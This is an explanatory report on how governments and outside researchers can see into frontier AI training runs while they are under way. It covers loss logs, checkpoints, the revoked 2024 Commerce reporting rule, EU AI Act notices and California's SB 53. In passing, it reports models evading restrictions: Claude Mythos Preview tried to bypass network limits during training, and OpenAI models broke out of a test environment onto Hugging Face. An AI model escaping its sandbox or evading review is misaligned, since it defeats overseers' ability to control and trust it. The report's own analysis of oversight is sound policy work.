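# Government reporting and outside visibility into frontier AI training runs while they are in progress

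## What happens during a frontier training run, and what is there to see?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. In late 2026, these are the newest models in OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini families. A developer makes such a model in a training run, a computation that runs on tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. The run consists mainly of pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text and other data, and post-training, in which the developer turns it into an assistant or an agent that can carry out tasks. Most people outside the company learn the details only when the finished model is released.

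Governments have started to ask for information about models that are still being trained, and independent researchers have tried to work some of it out for themselves. Mid-run visibility means anything that people outside the developer can learn about a model before its training ends. How much they can learn depends first on what evidence a run produces while it is in progress.

### The basic measures

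A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a run, and several laws set duties for runs above a threshold such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Chip makers rate their chips by peak speed, in FLOP per second. No chip works at its peak for a whole run, because it spends part of the time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Utilisation is the share of the peak that the run achieves. For example, a chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second that averages 4 × 10^14 is running at 40% utilisation.

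Loss is the model's average prediction error. Developers cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the model give a probability to every possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really came next, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Here the perplexity is 4, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower is better for both measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer writes that developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining (Kaplan, 2026).

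A checkpoint is a copy of the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, saved at one moment of the run. Developers save checkpoints routinely, partly because a hardware failure could otherwise erase weeks of work. Anyone with the file, the software to run it and enough chips can load and test the model.

### From chip orders to release

Work on a model starts long before pretraining, as the developer tests designs in small experiments, settles the size of the model and the data, and reserves or builds computing capacity. Outsiders can see this stage best, because data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI, a research institute, uses satellite and permit data to track their compute, power use and construction. It estimates that the Anthropic–Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has computing power equal to roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a power capacity of about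 1.1 gigawatts. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that this visibility gave regulators an advantage for several years, because larger pretraining runs need scarce chips and energy, and a regulator who tracks those can tell which companies are scaling up.

A busy data centre is weak evidence of a training run. Epoch AI concluded from media reports that most of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2024 went to experiments, rather than to training runs or serving customers. A single run can also use several sites. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 as examples. One site's power draw could therefore be high when no frontier run is under way, or unremarkable when the site is handling part of one. Company accounts can help distinguish training from other uses of compute, but they arrive late. Epoch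 AI could compare research compute with final training runs at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai because both had published their spending in order to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

Staff decisions are another early sign. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next frontier model from November to January at the earliest, and was moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment, security and related work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anyone working there would have known from the reassignments alone that something had changed, but the public knew because Amodei chose to write an essay about it.

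Once pretraining begins, the loss log is the richest record of the run. Engineers watch it throughout, since a sudden jump in loss can mean faulty hardware or bad data. Companies publish almost none of this information. On 22 November 2026, however, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal perplexity measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), and admitted that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. Two days later METR, an outside evaluation group, used just 13 data points to calculate that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year up to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times faster (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

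OpenAI had published one number per model, though, not the curve of any single run. The test text came from OpenAI's own codebase. Scores from different companies do not compare well because they depend on how each company splits up its text and what data it uses, as Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. They are more useful for following one company over time.

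Anthropic followed with its own figures on 4 December. They included three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press. The August model had therefore existed for at least three months before outsiders could place it on a chart. At about the same time, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish remarked that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. Outside estimates had apparently been consistently too high, and outsiders had no way to tell.

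The training data also changes during pretraining. The developer's report on *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), an open-weight Chinese model, gives an unusually detailed schedule: 14.6 trillion tokens of broad text, then 3 trillion tokens with more code and higher-quality material, then a "mid-training" stage of 750 billion tokens aimed at software engineering and tool use. About four fifths of the tokens came before the more specialised material. A checkpoint from the middle of such a run has been trained on little of the material that will make the model a good programmer.

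Post-training starts with a model that can continue a text fluently but may not follow instructions, answer in the expected format or refuse unsafe requests, according to *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial for engineers. Developers first train the model on example answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This can make a model much more capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability, a gap that Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes largely to reinforcement learning. Their pretraining loss was roughly the same, so someone who saw only the loss log would have thought them about equally capable.

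Post-training leaves transcripts, which record what the model did in each attempt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills that the company gave only to selected partners, describes a review of several hundred thousand transcripts, which an older Claude model summarized. In about 0.05% of training episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions to reach the internet and shortcut its task, and in about 0.01% it succeeded. The reviewers had this evidence during training, but the public read about it in April, in the finished system card.

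### Testing and internal use

Developers test and use models while still training them, which makes oversight harder than it would be if the three stages happened in order. Anthropic saves checkpoints, which it calls snapshots, at various points in training and tests them as it goes. It used to let staff use a snapshot as soon as these tests looked acceptable. With Mythos Preview, early signs of very strong capabilities worried the company enough to add a 24-hour review, during which a small group ran about a dozen kinds of test before the model could act as an agent on internal systems. Staff began using the first early version on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the system card came out on 7 April.

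Internal use means that a developer's staff work with a model that nobody else can access. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that companies appear to have used this way before release. Internal use may become more common for the strongest systems. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected a public release, though the sample is small. Internal use can itself be dangerous, and because the public normally finds out about a model when it goes on sale, it might never learn of one that is only used internally.

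Outsiders learn the most about a model at release, the last stage of the process. Outside testers, including government bodies, usually get access shortly before then. The published results describe the finished model. For example, the test results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 come from the final snapshots unless the text specifies otherwise.

### How long the stages last

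The best public evidence on duration is a table of training times from Epoch AI. It contains six models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and their training times range from 89 to 104 days: GPT-4 took 95 days, Gemini 1.0 Ultra 100, Mistral Large 104, Nemotron-4 340B 92, Llama 3.1-405B 89 and Grok 3 90. Grok 3 used about 17 times the compute of GPT-4 in slightly less time, so the additional compute came from more and faster chips.

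That seems slightly at odds with the trend Epoch AI fits to 38 frontier language models since 2020, in which training time grows by a factor of about 1.4 each year. Much of the increase seems to have happened early (GPT-3 took 15 days in 2020). Epoch AI also argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer could get a better result by starting later with better chips and algorithms. It expected frontier runs to reach that limit around 2027, give or take two years. The newest frontier model in the table of training times dates from February 2025, so the figure of "about three months" covers models from 2023 to early 2025, and the 2026 models may differ.

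Only scattered cases show how long the later stages take. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4, about twice as long as the training time in Epoch AI's table. Mythos Preview went from first internal use to a published system card in six weeks. Release dates alone are not enough to work out how long each stage took. According to Rojas, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Haiku 5.5 in October and two further models on 9 November. At that pace, either the runs overlap or several releases share one round of pretraining, and an outsider cannot easily tell which.

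### The example run

A hypothetical run, whose numbers describe no real model, makes it easier to compare what different rules and methods would reveal. The developer uses 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation. Pretraining starts on 1 March and takes 100 days, in line with the older runs above. The 60 days of post-training and 30 days of testing are round numbers based on much less evidence.

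| Stage of the example run | Dates | What accumulates inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1 March to 8 June | Log of loss, power and utilisation records, checkpoints |
| Post-training | 9 June to 7 August | Transcripts, grader scores, more checkpoints, early test results |
| Testing before release | 8 August to 6 September | Final test results, decisions about safeguards and release |
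| Release | 7 September | Published documents |

Training ends on 7 August, so what an outsider learns after that date doesn't count as mid-run visibility. In real runs, the stages are less clearly separated. If this developer did what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, its staff could already be using an early version in July.

### Four grades of visibility

Proposals for monitoring a training run differ mainly in how much access they give outsiders. The four levels are notice that a run exists, periodic written reports, access to checkpoints, and people on site.

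The least burdensome form of reporting is notice, in which the developer tells a government that a run is starting or about to start, with its rough size and expected end. An official can then tell who is training something large and when to have testers ready. In the example, a notice on 1 March would give a testing body more than five months to prepare for August. Officials would learn almost nothing about what the model can do, beyond what they might guess from the run's size.

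Periodic written reports cover the run's progress. A monthly report could give the loss so far, changes of plan, security incidents and the results of the company's own tests, and a government could ask whether the model is turning out stronger than its makers expected. For Mythos Preview, the truthful answer at some point before 24 February would have been yes. The weakness is that the company writes the report. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote of Anthropic's own publications, which run to hundreds of pages, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line Ball (2026) highlighted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

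With access to checkpoints, outsiders can test what the model can do today instead of relying on the results the company chooses to share. In the example, they could load the copy saved on 19 April, halfway through pretraining, and run their own tests. The results might not mean much, because the specialised data arrives late and post-training adds so much. Short tests also miss things. Anthropic found that its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview did not catch the model's most concerning behaviour, even though the reviewers had far better access than any outsider has had to a half-trained model. That behaviour was discovered only in later internal use, under monitoring.

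An embedded evaluator, an independent assessor with access close to an employee's, could see things that never appear in the files a developer sends out. The evaluator could read the transcripts, ask engineers why they restarted a run, and see whether managers act on a bad test result or explain it away. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists embedded evaluators among Amodei's proposed principles for legislation, separately from testing and auditing. Of the four arrangements, only this one would let an outsider check whether the written reports omit anything important. But an evaluator at one developer would not know that a competitor had started a run on 1 March, so a government would still need the notice to learn of it.

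## What would the 2023 executive order and the 2024 Commerce rule have made developers report?

In 2024 the United States came close to having a permanent system of notices and written reports on large training runs. It started with Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it can put duties on private companies only if a law authorises it. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct parts of industry for national defence.

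### Section 4.2 of the order

Section 4.2 of the 2023 executive order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports "on an ongoing basis" from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". Companies had to describe any training under way or planned, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They had to say who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected those weights. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities. Until the government's standards body, NIST, wrote guidance on red-teaming, companies had to include the results of any such tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication.

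The duty to report on training clearly applied to unfinished runs. It is less clear whether the red-teaming duty did, because it concerned "any developed" model, and a company could argue that a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining is not yet a developed model.

The definition of a dual-use foundation model had a similar difficulty, because nobody can be sure how capable a model will be before it exists. A model qualified if it had at least tens of billions of parameters and performed very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or evading human control. Until Commerce chose something better, the order used compute as a stand-in for capability, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

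The example run does about 3.5 × 10^26 operations in pretraining, over three times the general threshold of 10^26, which it passes on 29 March. A run on the same chips would pass the biological threshold in about 42 minutes. A biology model that took less than an hour to train could therefore be reportable, which would leave very little time to observe the run in progress.

Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The order also directed Commerce to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their chips. This was the only part of section 4.2 under which someone other than the developer would have told the government about a training run.

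### What companies reported in 2024

On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and surveys of defence-related industries, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Around the same time, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at Stanford's Hoover Institution that the administration was preparing to use the Act to learn about large training runs and the safety tests companies were doing, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). The White House soon announced that Commerce had begun requiring reports, and a legal commentary on Mondaq concluded that the announcement probably referred to the BIS survey.

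The Act bars officials from publishing the answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence. Some of the survey's questions apparently covered the subjects that SIIA, a software trade association, raised in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024). SIIA asked BIS to update its list of general benchmarks over time and to refine its questions about tests for dangerous capabilities. It also objected to a focus on "pausing" development or deployment, and pointed out that outside evaluators are rarely in a position to decide whether a model is fit for release.

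Reporting was mandatory in 2024, but the public record shows only one round, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later called a "pilot survey" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the duty to share details of the most powerful models remained in effect until Biden left office. That is true of the order itself, but regular reports depended on a rule that BIS had only proposed.

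### The proposed rule

BIS announced the rule on 9 September 2024, and the Federal Register published it two days later as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It would have applied to "covered U.S. persons": American citizens and permanent residents, organisations set up under American law, including their foreign branches, and any individual in the United States. A Chinese company training a model in China with its own staff would not have had to report anything to BIS.

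One of the two triggers for reporting was a training run of more than 10^26 operations, though biological models were left to a separate survey. BIS defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and named reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example, so post-training counted. The definition left some doubt about where one run ends and the next begins, for instance when a company builds several models on the same pretraining. CCIA, a technology trade association, complained that the definition was unclear and asked for a list of exempt activities.

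The other trigger was acquiring, building or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second. Biden's order had set the network speed at 100 gigabits and counted only machines in a single data centre. BIS tripled the speed and dropped the data centre condition, so a cluster spread over several sites could qualify if the links between them were fast enough. A cluster of that size needs about 12 days at full speed to do 10^26 operations, or 29 days at 40% utilisation. The example developer's 100,000 chips have a combined peak of exactly 10^20. They would have counted under the order, but the rule required more than 10^20, so the developer would have needed one more chip to reach the threshold.

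Developers would have emailed BIS a notice each quarter, on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, listing any qualifying run or cluster planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The company would have had 14 days to correct a notice or answer that BIS found incomplete, and seven days to answer a request for clarification. The questions had to cover the subjects in Biden's order but could go beyond them, so BIS could have asked for loss curves or early test results without changing the rule. A company with nothing left to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

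BIS expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies. It promised to keep their reports confidential under section 705 of the Defense Production Act. Companies that failed to report risked criminal prosecution, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024).

Section 705 lets the president require reports, inspect a company's records and premises, and take sworn testimony. BIS proposed to use only the first of these powers. Its rule would have required notices and written answers, but would not have given officials access to checkpoints or a place inside the company.

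### The example run on this calendar

The table shows what would have happened if the developer had settled its plans by early October and BIS had sent its questions on the day each notice was due. The second assumption is optimistic, since the rule set no deadline for BIS to send its questions.

| Date | State of the run | What the developer sends | What officials could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
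| 15 October, the year before | Planned | Notice | A run above 10^26 operations is due to start within six months |
| 14 November | Planned | Answers | Plans, security measures, who will hold the weights |
| 15 January | Planned | Notice | The run is still going ahead |
| 14 February | Planned | Answers | Changes since November |
| 1 March | Pretraining starts | Nothing | Nothing new |
| 15 April | Day 46 of pretraining | Notice | Training is under way |
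| 15 May | Day 76 of pretraining | Answers | Security, progress if BIS asks, perhaps early tests |
| 15 July | Day 37 of post-training | Notice | Training continues |
| 14 August | Day 7 of final testing | Answers | Probably the first useful red-team results |
| 7 September | Release | Nothing | What the public learns |
| 14 November | Model on sale for ten weeks | Answers | Results of the tests that finished in September |

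Officials would have known of the plan four and a half months before training began, which is about the lead time the rule was designed to give. Developers would have filed a notice every three months covering the next six, so any run planned well in advance would have been reported three to six months before it started. That is enough time to hire testers or find out whether a rival was planning something similar.

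Late decisions would have shortened the warning. If the developer had settled on the run in late January, its first notice would have been due on 15 April, when the run would already have done about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. In the worst case, a company could have decided on a run just after one due date, started the next day and nearly finished a 100-day pretraining before the next due date. Companies rarely commit this many chips after only a few days' thought, so this gap would probably have mattered less in practice.

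The government would have learned what the model could do much later. Suppose that on 16 June, a week into post-training, the developer's own tests show that the model is far better at breaking into computer networks than expected. The developer has already submitted its May answers, and the next are due on 14 August. The rule does not require it to tell anyone sooner. If an official sent a clarifying question in June, the company would have to reply within a week, but the official would first need a reason to ask.

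Claude Mythos Preview could have fallen into such a gap if the rule had been in force in 2026. One set of answers would have been due by 14 February and the next notice on 15 April, and the six weeks from the model's first internal use to its system card fit between those dates. BIS might have known for months that a large run was coming and still have learned about the model's hacking skills from the published system card.

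Some supporters of the rule noticed this problem. Chaudhry (2024) wrote the comment *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks. He argued that important developments could happen within days, between two reports, and asked for notice of unforeseen dangerous capabilities within a week. Palisade Research, also a non-profit, wanted companies to report major capability gains with imminent security implications within five days. In the June case, these deadlines would have been 23 June and 21 June, about eight weeks before the August answers.

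Both proposals still rely on the company to recognise the danger and admit it. Chaudhry therefore asked for raw red-team data, including odd results that companies tend to discard, and for details of the testers' expertise and conflicts of interest. Palisade wanted BIS to interview employees every quarter and to choose them itself from a staff list. Both Chaudhry and Palisade wanted a channel for employees to report concerns directly. Of these measures, the interviews would have come closest to giving BIS the access an embedded evaluator has, though an official who visits every three months would miss a lot.

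### Burden and security

Industry groups mostly accepted that the government could collect information but argued about how often it should do so. BIS estimated that reporting would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. Divided equally among 15 companies, the most BIS expected, that is about 333 hours each, or 83 hours per quarterly report. CCIA (2024), SIIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) all considered this much too low. The Chamber wrote that engineers, testers, business forecasters and lawyers would have to work on every report. It also described 333 hours as the maximum for each company, but if the total is fixed, 333 is the minimum, because fewer companies would each have more hours of work. With five companies, each would spend 1,000 hours.

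The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) replied that the cost is small compared with the cost of training these models. The figures support this. Even if BIS's estimate of 333 hours was ten times too low, each company would need fewer than two full-time employees to do the work, while the developer in the example is running 100,000 chips.

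A less frequent schedule, on the other hand, would have made the reports much less useful to officials. CCIA wanted reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions. With due dates in January and July, the answers that reached BIS on 14 August in the table would have arrived on 13 September, six days after the model went on sale. Anthropic also asked for half-yearly reports and more time to answer, according to *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024), an Institute for Law & AI analysis.

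SIIA had a better argument about volume, warning that a broad survey could give BIS so much data that the useful parts would be harder to find. Granting Chaudhry's request for raw test data would have made this worse unless BIS hired people able to read it. Palisade's suggestion of a short summary form for non-experts would have helped officials find the main points, but the companies writing the summaries would have decided what those points were.

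Both supporters and opponents of the rule worried about the security of the reports. Under the rule, companies would have sent notices to an ordinary government email address. SIIA pointed out that emailing an encrypted file and then its password offers little protection if someone has broken into the inbox, and suggested a secure portal. The Center for AI Policy, which supported the rule, recommended encrypted file sharing. Opponents saw a larger danger that the data could give foreign adversaries a "target list" of American computing sites, a warning Representative Nancy Mace repeated at a March 2024 hearing recorded in the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024).

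BIS answered that the law required it to keep the reports confidential, but that would not stop a foreign hacker. The list of sites was probably the smaller risk, since satellite images already reveal the largest data centres. BIS also planned to collect descriptions of how each company guards its model weights, which would be much more useful to a thief. The same is true of trade secrets, which the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, gave as a reason to withdraw the rule. Better storage would have reduced the risk but not removed it, and collecting less information would have left less to steal.

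### Should compute decide who reports?

The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology think tank, agreed that the government would benefit from knowing more about the AI industry, but objected to using compute to decide who had to report. It argued that a large model can be harmless and a smaller one dangerous, so BIS should base thresholds on performance instead. It also worried about open-source projects, where many people contribute and it may be unclear who "owns" or "possesses" the weights.

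Compute is a crude measure of danger, but BIS needed a test that a company could apply six months before training, when there is no performance to measure. A performance threshold would have given up this early notice, the rule's main strength. The Center for AI Policy supported compute as an interim measure that BIS could revise, and the order already required Commerce to update it. It seems more sensible to use both, with compute triggering the notice and test results triggering an urgent report, much as Chaudhry and Palisade proposed. CCIA and SIIA accepted the threshold but wanted a standard way of counting operations, so that two companies with identical runs would report the same number.

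### Was it legal?

The broadest objection was that Biden had no authority to demand the reports. At the March hearing Mace called the use of the Defense Production Act "executive overreach" and illegal. She cited a letter from the attorneys general of 20 states, who argued that the Act lets the government promote and prioritise production but not act as gatekeeper for a new technology. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation added that the Act is for emergencies. In its account of a later budget hearing, *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), the foundation complained that Raimondo answered a question about this by listing other uses of the Act, such as for semiconductors.

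Bullock replied more fully that section 705 is a separate power to gather information, and that it covers whatever the president considers "necessary or appropriate" for administering the Act. Bullock also pointed out that Congress has widened the Act's definition of national defence to include homeland security and critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties have used the Act for non-military purposes, for example to supply California with natural gas during its energy crisis in 2000–2001, and BIS had already surveyed the AI industry under section 705 in 1994.

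Yet Bullock also acknowledged that officials had mainly used section 705 for one-off surveys that ended in a written assessment, so a reporting duty with no end date was new. This may explain why BIS spent so much of its notice on missiles, aircraft and signals intelligence. It argued that military suppliers would soon depend on these models, so the government had to know which ones were coming and whether they were reliable and secure. This was an indirect justification for a rule that was also supposed to warn of biological weapons and self-replicating software, but the Act more or less required it.

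Bullock seems to have the better case on the wording of the statute. The 20 attorneys general were describing the Act's production powers, and a duty to answer questions about a training run does not stop anyone from training. No court ruled on the question. Bullock thought that only the companies subject to the rule could easily sue, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI objected in principle to mandatory reports. OpenAI asked BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security. The Center for AI Policy wanted Congress to authorise the reports explicitly, which would have settled the legal question and made the reports harder for a new president to cancel.

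### The revocation

Bullock expected the reporting requirements to last unless the next administration changed course. On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order as part of a long list of reversals, according to the law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025). According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the revocation halted both the proposed rule and the requirement to give safety test results to the government.

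BIS had proposed the rule only four months earlier and had not finalised it, so no developer sent it a quarterly notice under the rule. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed and never finalised.

The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which was refusing to let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026) explained in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the Act is ambiguous enough to help either side, depending on what the government demands. An administration that wanted reports on training runs could try section 705 again, but Trump has so far preferred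 voluntary arrangements. His June 2026 order set up a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release and, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing.

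## What must developers tell governments about training now?

Since Trump revoked Biden's order, no federal law in the United States has required developers to report their training runs. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that company leaders signed an accord with Trump that month, but it is voluntary, like the testing framework in Executive Order 14409. Binding duties now come mainly from the European Union and three American states. The EU's law comes closest to the notice that BIS wanted.

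### The EU's two-week notice

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly, those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU). It presumes a model is in this class once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or "it becomes known that it will be met".

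The example run passes 10^25 operations in just under three days, on 3 March. A developer that waited until then would have until 17 March to notify the Commission, with 83 days of pretraining left. But a developer that reserves 100,000 chips for 100 days already knows roughly how much computing it will do. If it settled its plans on 5 October, the two weeks would end on 19 October, more than four months before training starts. The Act's preamble supports this earlier date, noting that developers plan their computing in advance and so can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission also expects developers to estimate the total before the main pretraining run begins.

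Because plans change, a developer could still delay by arguing that it did not "know" anything until its board approved the budget or the chips were running. The difference between October and March matters to an official who needs to hire testers, though even March is more than five months before the model goes on sale.

The developer only has to supply the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. It can add arguments for why the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. It does not have to report the training loss, early test results or security problems. If the developer does not notify the Commission, but the Commission learns about the model some other way, the Commission can classify the model as a systemic risk on its own initiative.

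A more serious gap concerns models that companies keep for themselves, which may include the most capable ones. The Act applies to developers that place models on the EU market, and it excludes research and development before that point. This exclusion fits awkwardly with a notice that can fall due before training starts. The most natural reading is that a developer planning to sell the model in Europe owes the notice, while one planning to keep the model for its own research can argue that it owes nothing.

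### What the Code of Practice adds during development

A developer can show that it meets its other duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed that summer, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

A signatory has four weeks from its Article 52 notice to adopt a written safety framework, and then five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The framework must define risk levels and estimate when the company will have a model at a higher level than any it has now. This forecast could be more useful than the notice to officials trying to look ahead, because it concerns what models will be able to do and not just how large they are.

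The Code also requires testing before a model is finished. Developers must choose points during the model's life to run lighter tests. They can define these points by, for example, time, training compute, stage of development or how many people have access. In the example run, the developer might choose 29 March, when the run passes 10^26 operations, the end of pretraining on 8 June, and the first internal use in July.

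The developer does not have to send those results to the AI Office at the time. They go into a model report, which is due when the model reaches the market on 7 September. The Code therefore requires the company to test the unfinished model, but if the test on 8 June goes badly, the AI Office might not learn of it until three months later.

Serious incidents have much shorter deadlines. Signatories have two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Such breaches include theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights out of the company.

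### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers had these duties for a year before the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a report in the Chinese business press, lists the new powers: the AI Office can demand documents and information, evaluate models and require access to them, order corrective measures, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments, delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but the powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

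*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before their release. If officials used this power early enough, they would have access to an unfinished model. It is less certain that they could demand a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining, because a developer would probably cite the exclusion for research before a model reaches the market.

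The AI Office has begun by asking developers for information, and sent its first formal requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the requests to leading developers covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she would not name the companies (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers this threat new in connection with specific incidents.

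Officials can request information at any point in a run, which makes requests more flexible than quarterly reports, but they have to know that there is something to ask about. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. An Article 52 notice would at least tell the AI Office which models to ask about. The Commission has also opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers to report violations. They may know about problems that would never appear in a notice.

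### Is starting a run enough in California?

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The statute also counts computing that the developer intends to use, so the developer in the example is covered when it starts training on 1 March, 28 days before its run reaches the threshold.

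A developer has nothing to report on the day SB 53 first covers it. The law does not require it to tell California that a run has begun, how large the run will be or when it should end. Early coverage mainly means that the developer has to be ready for duties that arise later.

The law places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and update it at least once a year. The framework must cover models that only employees use (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It must also explain how the company assesses risk before it uses a new model extensively in-house, including the risk that the model gets around the company's own controls. Internal use can begin while training continues, so this is one of the parts of the law that can apply to an unfinished model.

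Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes these summaries as quarterly and part of a "continuous feedback loop". This slightly overstates the requirement, because the statute lets a developer set another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. An earlier version of the bill would have made the risk assessments public. Legislators dropped this, and the office now receives confidential summaries, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

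How much warning California gets depends largely on when staff start using the model relative to the reporting dates. Suppose the example developer reports at the end of each calendar quarter and its staff start using an early version of the model on 1 July. The first summary that has to cover this use is due on 30 September, 23 days after the model goes on sale. If staff had started in mid-June, officials could have learned about it from the summary due on 30 June, more than two months before release.

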